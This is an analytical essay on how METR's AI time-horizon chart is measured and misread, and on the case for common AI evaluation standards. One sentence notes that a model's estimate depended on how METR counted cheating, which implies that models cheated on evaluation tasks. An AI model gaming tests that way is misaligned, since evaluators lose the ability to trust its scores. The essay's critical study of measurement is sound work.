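"12 hours" and "1 hour 10 minutes" are equally accurate summaries of the same results, so a headline writer can make the model sound ten times more or less capable by choosing between them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the emphasis on the larger figure, arguing in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar when the main weakness of these systems is unreliability.

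METR also publishes the 80% horizon, but not a 99% one. The formula would give Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure would depend almost entirely on a few failures at very easy tasks. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks.

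A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Straight lines and starting dates

The chart's vertical axis is usually logarithmic, so steady doubling makes a straight line and it is easier to judge whether the rate of growth has changed. METR's original paper found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A linear axis makes the latest models look far more dramatic. The same data would look flat for years and then shoot upwards, because a 4-minute horizon would sit at less than 1% of the height of a 12-hour one.

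A logarithmic axis also makes wide margins of error look modest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower bound, or about 3.7 doublings. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the interval covers as much height on the chart as 16 months of progress.

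The rate of growth depends on where the line starts. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three starting dates and two versions of its task collection:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

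METR did not rerun the oldest models, so the first figure for the new tasks includes some old results. A writer could use this one update to report either that AI's time horizon grows less than fourfold a year or that it grows seventeenfold. The essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put recent growth at about tenfold, up from about threefold before 2024, and took this as a sign that artificial general intelligence might be only about three years away, although it expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

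News reports can also confuse estimates from different periods. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

### How much the hours can move

METR first reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling its own tasks and results and refitting the curve each time. The METR commentary says it is unclear whether the "true" figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

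The interval was so wide mainly because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. In January 2026 METR expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the times for the rest were estimates. On the new collection, the horizon of Opus 4.5 became 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval was narrower, from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

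Estimates for other models changed more, with GPT-5's horizon rising by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 falling by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the line became steeper, even though the models were the same. METR concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

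Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it hard to set an upper limit on its ability. Its 12-hour estimate was about twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Lee thinks this result did a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress, but says the acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

### Why a better model can get a shorter horizon

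The METR note from March 2026 examined how much the results depend on the analysis. It followed a correction to the curve-fitting method, which had made recent models' curves too shallow and so inflated their 50% horizons. The correction lowered some of these horizons by up to 20%.

Replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If it predicts a 99.9% chance of success on tasks where the model succeeds only 90% of the time, the fit is so poor that the fitting program produces a flatter curve. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and no task in the collection is longer than 30 hours, leaving few results to lower the estimate.

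As a demonstration, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its record was now strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. A reader who took the 50% horizon as a simple measure of ability would conclude that the model had become worse.

METR also tested how well each method predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The method that gave every model the same slope predicted best. By a calculation from METR's figures, that method put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours before any adjustment for errors in the human times.

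A few tasks can affect the result as much as the curve does. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models, but it reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that difference came from RE-Bench, a small set of long AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

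Errors in the human times create another bias, which probably inflates the horizons of the most capable models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam include people who had a lucky day. One attempt to correct for this bias reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR warns that the true effect could range from no reduction to 60%.

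Most of these alternatives fall within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, so anyone who took that interval seriously would have had little reason to be surprised by 7 or 8 hours. Readers who remembered only "12 hours" would have thought the estimate was far more precise than it was.

### The chart runs out of hard tasks

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A model that passes nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and its results wouldn't show which. However, dots above the 16-hour mark look much the same as the others on the chart.

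Marcus describes a wave of panic on social media after this update. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph because METR could no longer find the limits of the model's ability. Marcus replied that plenty of room remained at an 80% success rate. Both points are reasonable. The 80% horizon was still within the range of the tasks, but METR could no longer say how far the headline figure had risen.

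GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon estimate also depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. By then, differences between the newest models' headline time horizons often reflected decisions about scoring.

METR published an expanded evaluation on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult.

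In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. They considered none of the designs useful, but they graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

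Results on the same task can support both the headline "No AI-designed evaluation was useful" and the headline "AI rises from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year". The first is based on pass-or-fail scoring, and the second on scoring that gives partial credit for getting closer.

### What critics dispute

The most detailed attack on the chart is *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), in which the researcher Nathan Witkin argues that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

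Witkin first complains that the tasks are unrealistic. They can be scored automatically, rarely penalise a single mistake, involve no other people or agents, and take place in environments that change only when the agent acts. The original paper listed these differences and rated most of its tasks for "messiness", or how closely they resembled difficult real work. None of the models tested by then succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

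METR accepts most of the facts. On its chart page, it says that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. It also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. METR still considers the growth rate informative about software and research tasks, while Witkin doubts that the chart measures anything of substance.

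OpenAI's internal data suggest that the headline horizon overstates what agents can do in ordinary research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a model from February, predicts about 66% to 75% on two-to-four-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks are different.

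Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts which extend METR's chart are badly misleading, and that the gap between them and actual work inside OpenAI and Google is growing. OpenAI's figures do weaken those forecasts, but they also show the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months, which is fast progress by most standards.

Part of the gap may come from whose time is counted. METR's contractors see each task for the first time, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee could do in two hours. A researcher who already knows the project might need only 30 minutes for the same task. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, one of its two-hour tasks could be much harder than a two-hour METR task.

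#### The people behind the hours

Witkin's second complaint is that the human times come from a sample far too small and too biased to represent software engineers in general. The original paper used 286 successful attempts for the 97 tasks from METR's main collection, about three per task. METR recruited many of the participants through its employees' professional networks.

Witkin also objects that METR paid participants by the hour, which might encourage them to work slowly. METR's bonuses for success and speed weaken this objection. A successful participant received an extra half of the hourly rate for each hour of the average completion time, and the fastest also received the full rate for each of those hours. If the rate is $100 and the average time is four hours, someone who finishes first in two hours earns $200 in wages and $600 in bonuses, for a total of $800. Someone who succeeds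 in six hours also earns $800, but works three times as long. But a person with no hope of finishing first still earns more by taking longer.

METR has not answered Witkin by name in its published notes, but the METR commentary contains a general reply. It accepts that different reasonable conventions for human times could change horizons by more than 25%, and that top engineers would be faster than METR's participants. It argues that the growth rate matters more than any single horizon. If people took twice as long as they should have on every task, earlier and later horizons would all double, so the doubling time would stay the same.

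This defence fails if the errors depend on a task's length. If METR overestimated the length of only its longest tasks, recent models would look too good and older ones would be unaffected, so the trend line would be too steep. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this possibility about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have no measured human completion times.

An independent reanalysis mostly supports METR on this point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people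 could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger participants had attempted harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

#### Tasks that models may have seen

Witkin also suspects that models had seen many of the tasks in training. Witkin could identify 35 groups of tasks in the main collection, of which 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public questions. METR's later test weakens this objection, because most models did about as well on private tasks alone. The test does not rule out contamination in the original results. METR's definition of "public" may also be narrower than Witkin's, since it counts tasks that METR has listed.

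On the evidence so far, readers can put more trust in the broad claim that time horizons on these kinds of tasks have grown exponentially than in any model's position on the chart, which is what headlines about a new model usually report.

### Hours of human work and hours of AI work

A 12-hour "time horizon" on METR's chart refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours. The term can sound like the time an AI can work before it needs help, and METR corrects this misreading first among the questions it answers about the chart. An agent that succeeds at a 12-hour task usually finishes several times faster than a person, partly because it can often write code in one go. An agent might also run for 24 hours on a task that takes a person 30 minutes and still fail.

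Even careful journalism can blur the distinction between how long a task takes a human and how long an AI agent can work. The feature in The Indian Express introduces METR's work by saying that people wanted to know how long agents "could work before getting stuck". It later correctly describes the measure in human hours, but then says that agents complete tasks of this length "reliably", although the headline figure is for a 50% success rate. A reader could easily conclude that a model with a 12-hour horizon can work unsupervised for 12 hours and will probably finish the job.

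Another common mistake is to apply a time horizon measured on software tasks to every kind of work. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus criticised the reaction to METR's original paper more than the research, writing that the paper never claimed to cover tasks in general but that people on social media claimed it did. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. According to the METR commentary, time horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. A claim that "AI can do 12-hour tasks" may therefore be roughly right for programming but wrong by as much as a factor of 100 for filling in forms on a screen.

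Long horizons are especially easy to misread because people interpret them through their experience of work. A three-year job involves colleagues, managers and changing goals, while METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no conversation with a person. According to the commentary, a three-year horizon would therefore have no settled meaning. It could describe an AI that completes a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or one that can complete it without a manager.

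METR's staff have tried to correct such misreadings. Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people are "reading too much into the graph", according to Thompson, a journalist who has compiled a list of myths about the chart. METR displays the intervals, explains the method and publishes its data, but a screenshot of the chart can leave out the explanations. According to Lee, readers had to move the cursor over the dot for Opus 4.6 to see that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

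### "Emergent" and "mirage" as headlines

The public could also misunderstand the debate over emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues used "emergent" in a technical sense, but in everyday language an ability that "emerges" might sound like one that a model developed by itself overnight.

People can just as easily read too much into the word "mirage." Someone who saw only the title of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues might think that the models had not really learned to do arithmetic. The researchers also softened their conclusion between the preprint and the conference version, so an accurate report on the preprint could still leave readers with a stronger claim than the final paper made.

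Whether a jump in ability appears depends on the metric, the test set and the gap between model sizes, which a short headline can't easily include. A writer could describe GPT-3's results on multiplication as "AI suddenly learns to multiply" or "AI's sudden abilities are an illusion", depending on whether they looked at exact match or edit distance.

### What is known about the effect on readers

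There is good evidence that people have misdescribed METR's chart and drawn large conclusions from it. Journalists and critics have recorded examples, and some writers have publicly explained how the chart changed their forecasts. Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said METR's benchmark was how many people first encountered the argument that AI will be a big deal.

The chart's influence on the wider public and on markets is harder to establish. The feature in The Indian Express says it may be only a slight exaggeration to claim that the chart is holding up the global stock market, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of continuing the trend. But those companies had many other reasons to invest, including growing sales and their own private tests, so the fact that spending rose along with the chart does not establish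 that one caused the other.

Similarly, people who became more worried about AI after a METR update may have been reacting to the model itself rather than the chart. Opus 4.6 was publicly available, so users could see what it did with their own code. Social media posts are also a poor sample of readers, since people who are unmoved by a chart are unlikely to post about it.

Claims about the effects of particular design choices need still more evidence. A logarithmic axis may hide how large recent gains are, visible error bars may make readers more cautious, and "fails half the time" may sound less impressive than "can do 12-hour tasks". It is also plausible that most readers ignore the axis and notice only that the line goes up. Anecdotes about the chart are not enough to establish which of these is true.

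An experiment could test how the presentation of results shapes readers' impressions of progress. Researchers would randomly assign people to see the same models' time horizons on a linear or a logarithmic axis, with or without intervals, and at a 50% or an 80% success rate. They would then ask readers what the latest model can do, how sure they are, and what they expect in a year. Because every group would see results for the same models, any consistent difference in the answers would come from the presentation. Questions with correct answers, such as whether a 12-hour time horizon means that the agent works for 12 hours, would let researchers separate misunderstanding from disagreement about the future.

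Experiments on epidemic charts, which also plot exponential growth, could suggest what to test, but their results might not carry over. A case count is a number of people, while a time horizon is an estimate from a fitted curve, and many readers misunderstand its unit. They could read the axis correctly and still be wrong about what the hours mean.

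## The argument for a common standard, premise by premise

A common standard would not stop people from confusing hours of human work with hours of AI work. It might stop two research teams from drawing opposite conclusions about one model because they scored it differently. The argument for adopting one has four premises:

1. The choice of metric and test set can change the conclusion a reader draws from a scaling curve.
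2. Readers cannot correct for that choice using what researchers now publish.
3. A common standard would correct more errors than it caused.
4. Researchers could agree on a standard and follow it at a reasonable cost.

Therefore, researchers should adopt a common standard.

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion if a less demanding remedy would work as well. If researchers published fuller records of their tests, readers might themselves correct for the choice of metric and questions, and there would be less reason to standardise either. So the proposal for a common record competes with the two more demanding proposals.

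The evidence for the first premise is strong. GPT-3's arithmetic scores showed a sudden jump, but when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same answers with a different metric, they showed steady improvement. METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55% when it expanded its task collection, although the model had not changed.

### Whether readers can correct for the choices

When testers run a simple test in different ways, readers may have little to correct for. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives the example of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Four popular testing programs use four different prompts for it, and their default temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses its words, are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Yet the scores that developers report match those of independent testers. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and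 temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but runs with identical settings varied by about as much. A test this short has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a smaller effect from the prompt could go unnoticed.

Agent tests are much more sensitive to setup. They run a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it act in several steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on the customer-service test tau-bench, depending on which interface testers used to reach its model.

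Outsiders often run open models through hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that the choice of host caused the most variation in results. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. One never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model scored the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted technical errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do, so a careful tester would see smaller differences. Still, the hosts handled a recent model noticeably worse than an established one. This could make the last point on a scaling curve plotted by release date too low, because independent testers want results for a new model as soon as possible, when its hosting has the most bugs.

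Developers also sometimes leave questions out. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 repairs because of technical problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 67% to 71%. Readers can work out that range only because OpenAI disclosed how many repairs it used.

Public records of AI tests usually omit settings needed to repeat them. Reuel and colleagues, who built Evaluation Cards, examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these records and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of these basic settings. The temperature was missing from 93.9%, and the records of agent tests never included the evaluation plan or its limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside tester had reported results. The outside testers had reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers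 had reported none.

The exact shares depend on which records researchers count and how they count them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes Every Eval Ever, the database of test results that Evaluation Cards draws on, and gives disclosure rates of "less than 25%" for temperature and 2% for the hosting platform. By either count, most readers cannot adjust for settings.

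They can rarely check one report against another either, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 sets of results differed by more than 5%. Undisclosed settings probably explain some of those differences, and sampling error probably explains others. Reuel and colleagues did not allow for sampling error, and gpt-oss's score on GPQA-Diamond could vary by 6 points without any change in settings.

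Academic papers have similar gaps. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact match was a metric in 81.3% and the only metric in 40.7%, while 20.9% used a metric that gives partial credit. Readers therefore often get an all-or-nothing score with no margin of error, which makes it hard to tell a missing ability from one that the test was too coarse to detect.

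The review stops at 2024 and covers papers that present new benchmarks, not companies' reports on new models. Its percentages are approximate, because reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. When a paper omits the margin of error, readers can calculate a simple one from the score and the number of questions, though it won't account for questions that are related to each other.

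Readers cannot do the same for perplexity. The Every Eval Ever team found it reported per token, per word and per byte. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 80, and the passage has 100 tokens, 80 words and 450 bytes. The three perplexities are

per token: exp(80/100) = 2.2

per word: exp(80/80) = 2.7

per byte: exp(80/450) = 1.2

All three describe the same predictions, but a reader who has only "perplexity 2.2" cannot convert it.

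The second premise is therefore true of agent tests and perplexity, but less true of simple multiple-choice tests. In most of these cases, the reader lacks information about the test, such as the scaffold, host or token count, and requiring everyone to use exact match would not supply it.

### Training to the test

A standard could also cause errors. If every developer has to report the same metric, each has a reason to raise its score by whatever means is easiest. Canada's industry department (ISED) warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming or limit innovation.

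Suppose the standard is accuracy on a public algebra test. A developer could generate thousands of variations on its questions and train a model on them. The model's score might rise from 60% to 90% while its accuracy on other algebra problems rose from 60% to 65%. Anyone who plotted the standard score would wrongly conclude that the model had improved rapidly at algebra. If several developers trained their models this way, their similar results would make that conclusion seem better supported.

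The usual reply is to keep part of the test private. In this example, a score of 90% on the public questions and 65% on similar private ones would expose the problem. ISED recommends this comparison, but adds that developers can use released questions to generate more training data, so a small private portion may not be enough. It argues that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of the questions.

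Others want more openness. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that powerful systems need consistent checks against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Taylor established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs Axiomatic AI. Public questions are easier for outsiders to check, but they can leak into training data. One compromise is to publish a few example questions, explain how the full set was written and checked, and have an independent body keep the other questions private.

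NIST (2026) has begun to do this with its AI Technology Evaluation programme. Organisations supply data that nobody else can see, developers submit models, and NIST runs them all with common metrics and scoring. It plans to publish each score with a measure of uncertainty.

Even a secret test can produce misleading scores if developers can submit models as often as they like. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and luck makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be almost 4 points too high. The test's operator would have to limit the number of attempts or publish all the results.

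### One metric for many purposes

Different decisions call for different metrics. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) proposed a four-stage method for organisations to build tests suited to their own goals, on the grounds that AI has too many uses for a fixed approach.

If accuracy had been the only standard metric, scaling curves would not have shown how little reliability improved in a study by researchers at Princeton University. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the study, in which the researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on agent benchmarks more than 500 times and scored them on twelve measures of reliability. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025. Overall reliability, which combined the consistency of the agents' behaviour, their robustness to changes in wording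 and conditions, and their ability to predict their own failures, improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they come from a small number of benchmarks.

Test settings raise the same difficulty. According to Epoch AI, a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but measuring the most a model can do requires leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Requiring the standard scaffold would make comparisons fairer but could lead researchers to underestimate dangerous abilities.

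A common standard can require several metrics at once, for example exact match, a partial-credit or continuous score, and success across repeated runs. It can also set different requirements for different cases, as aviation does. The Princeton researchers point out that aircraft systems have to meet different reliability targets depending on how serious a failure would be.

Several metrics also give developers several chances to find a flattering result. If a new model is no better than the last, and each of five independent metrics has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating an improvement, the chance that at least one will do so is

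1 − 0.95^5 = 23%

Researchers can prevent this by naming their main metric before they run the test, a practice called preregistration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice, and describes it as approving the experiments and a draft report before testers start working with the model. Preregistration is more convincing from an outside evaluator than from a developer, who could run the test privately, see which metric looks best, and then preregister that one.

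### A bad choice that everyone shares

A flaw in a common test would affect every scaling curve, and the agreement between curves could be mistaken for independent confirmation. If research teams use different tests, a flaw in one of them affects only some of the evidence.

Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, as an example. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so AIME scores would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. If every developer reported only AIME scores, nobody would see that weakness.

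A common test can also become too easy. Once most new models score close to the maximum, their curves flatten, and readers may conclude that AI has stopped improving. The people who maintain the standard may hesitate to replace the test because that would interrupt the record, and developers who do well on it would have a reason to defend it.

It would help if the rules required researchers to retire a test after two years, say, or once the leading models' scores were too high for the test to separate them. Researchers would give the same models both the old test and its replacement for a while, so that they could link the two scales, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index links old and new benchmarks. The link would be imperfect because new tasks can shift old results, as they did on METR's chart. But if researchers published both sets of scores, as METR did, readers could see how much of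 the change came from the new test.

### Who pays

A detailed standard would cost small research groups more, relative to their budgets, than it would cost the companies they study. Larger test sets add to the expense, especially for agents. The Every Eval Ever team estimates that reproducing the roughly 230,000 results in its database would cost up to $370,000, or about $1.60 each. The estimate leaves out agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, all of which need far more computation. A rule that required every study to include a long agent test could exclude most university groups.

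A common continuous metric would exclude outsiders in another way, because they often cannot obtain the probabilities at any price.

Requiring people to report more about the tests they already run costs them much less than requiring them to run more. Testing software can save most of the settings automatically. Small groups would also gain the most from other people's records, because they could reuse results they could not afford to produce. ISED suggests that expectations should be proportionate to the risk and potential impact of the system under test, which would put the heaviest duties on the developers of the most capable models.

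These replies are enough to defend a standard with several metrics, private questions and a set revision date, but not a single permanent metric or test. The objections about gaming and frozen choices also apply only weakly to a common record, because it gives developers no particular score to maximise.

### What happened with crash tests

Car safety ratings are a useful precedent because manufacturers have had decades to respond to them. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by insurers, introduced a test in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and ratings improved.

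In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn a good rating. The institute added a passenger-side rating the following year.

The common test had made drivers safer, as its designers intended. But manufacturers had neglected something just outside what it measured, which the institute discovered by varying the test. An AI standard would need an organisation with the money and authority to vary its tests, for example by rewording questions or changing the tools available to an agent, and to amend the standard if scores fell.

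Carmakers have fewer ways to influence a crash test than AI developers have to influence a benchmark. The institute crashes the kind of car people buy, whereas the same AI model can get very different scores with different scaffolds. A crash test also comes close to reproducing the harm people want to avoid, while it is often unclear how a benchmark score relates to useful or dangerous work. Cars improve slowly, so a crash test stays informative for many years. AI benchmarks can become too easy much sooner, so an AI standard would need revising more often.

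### What current guidance requires

Four sets of guidance give an idea of what evaluators might agree to. All four are voluntary.

| Guidance | Metric | Number of questions or runs | Uncertainty | Item-level results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026 | Should fit the purpose; same scoring for all models compared | Calculate the number needed "where possible"; run several trials | Report standard errors or intervals | Keep full logs; no duty to publish them |
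| Evaluation Cards, June 2026 | Record which one the tester used | No minimum | No required interval | Accepts them but does not require them |
| Canada (ISED) | Give the formula or code and the reasons for choosing it | No minimum | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations | No explicit requirement; keep some test data private |
| NIST's draft, January 2026 | Explain what the benchmark measures and how it fits the purpose | Weigh uncertainty against cost when choosing the number of trials | Report intervals or standard errors | Consider publishing them beside the averages |

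The entries for NIST's draft draw on the Princeton comment and on Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

None of the four documents prescribes a metric for everyone or sets a minimum number of questions. The three governmental ones recommend that evaluators report uncertainty, and all four favour better records. They therefore come much closer to supporting a common record than a common metric or test.

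The agreement on uncertainty still leaves important choices open, such as how to judge whether one model is better than another. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which implies a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. That is sound advice for 100 questions, but requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict as a general rule. With 1,000 questions and the same percentage scores, the intervals would still overlap slightly (80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%), but the difference would be statistically significant on an ordinary test. Comparing the models question by question would be better still, but this requires item-level results.

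Evaluators can also calculate the interval in different ways. In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied a statistical model called a generalised linear mixed model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Two evaluators who follow the advice to report an interval could therefore publish different intervals for the same answers.

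Some of the advice conflicts. The international network suggests that testers who adjust their prompts do so on 70% to 80% of the questions and use only the rest for the final score, so that they don't tailor the prompts to the questions that count. But on a 1,000-question test, this leaves only 200 to 300 questions for the score, and the margin of error at 50% accuracy grows from about 3 percentage points to 6 or 7. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that testers with a very large set can use a smaller share of it for adjustments.

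The network's document also leaves out agent tests, where undisclosed choices do the most damage, and refers readers to other guidance for them. NIST's draft covers agents, and NIST is developing guidance for other types of evaluation. On 24 November 2026 it invited comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. Separate documents make sense because a rule about prompts for a multiple-choice exam is little help in a study of human volunteers.

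Governments have not settled how strict a common format should be. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises discussions among the network's members and AI companies in San Diego in 2025. The members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, and that uncertainty estimates are critical. The participants did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, and they did not settle what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise or which details evaluators should keep secret. The network's July document still lists prioritisation as an open question.

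### How many people follow it

A database can be large without researchers having adopted a standard. Every Eval Ever contains results translated from 31 formats, many by automatic converters, so a developer's results can appear there even if the developer has never heard of the project. Coverage is also uneven. Five companies produced 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems.

Across 635 benchmarks in Evaluation Cards, the median record had only 10.7% of the desired information, and no record included a preregistration link. Most of these results probably predate the project, so the figures are better read as a starting point than as a sign that it has failed.

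Members of the two projects differ somewhat on what will change reporting habits. Jan Batzner, who co-leads Every Eval Ever, told IBM Research that reporting practices shift once the community sets a new standard. Reuel and colleagues are less optimistic about standards that depend on people filling in forms, because researchers have not widely adopted such standards. They instead collect what they can automatically and show readers what is missing. They give no grades and set no pass mark, so a developer who discloses nothing faces no penalty beyond visible gaps in the record.

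There is better evidence that a common record is technically workable. Every Eval Ever reran tasks from HELM, an established collection of language-model tests, and converted both the old and new results to its format. The scores mostly matched, and it traced the mismatches to faults in procedure. Epoch AI uses consistent, documented settings for all the models it tests itself, which shows that one organisation can apply common settings to competing companies' models.

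Independently administered common tests are at a much earlier stage. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to eventually run hundreds of tests, but the pace depends on its capacity and on how many developers and data owners volunteer.

So the obstacle to better records is mostly incentives. Developers already know which scaffold, temperature and limits they used, and they can withhold these details without losing customers. Journals could refuse papers that omit them, and large buyers could ask for them in contracts. Either step would probably do more than another voluntary template.

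### The three proposals compared

The premises give different results for a common metric, a common test and a common record.

| Proposal | What it would let readers correct | Main way it could mislead | Could researchers do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common metric | Differences in scoring, but not in questions or settings | Everyone could miss the same kind of progress | Yes for exact match; often not for continuous metrics |
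| Common test and settings | Differences in questions, prompts and scaffolds | Developers could train for it, and all curves would share its flaws | On a small scale, with an independent operator |
| Common record with item-level results | Differences in scoring, and comparisons of settings | Public answers could leak test questions | Yes for most tests, though few developers do |

A common metric achieves little without a common test set. If one team reports 60% exact match on two-digit addition and another reports 60% on four-digit addition, a reader cannot compare their models, even though both teams used the same metric. Requiring two metrics, such as exact match and a partial-credit score, would be more useful, because teams could not then publish only the curve that suited their argument. But that pair would be a poor fit for tests where there is no sensible way to give partial credit.

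Of the three, only a common test allows direct comparison between models from different companies. Readers can rescore an answer, but they cannot learn from documentation how a model would have answered a question it was never asked. It would be enough for each team to add one shared, regularly replaced test to its own. Readers could then compare models on the shared test and use the others to check whether the pattern held elsewhere.

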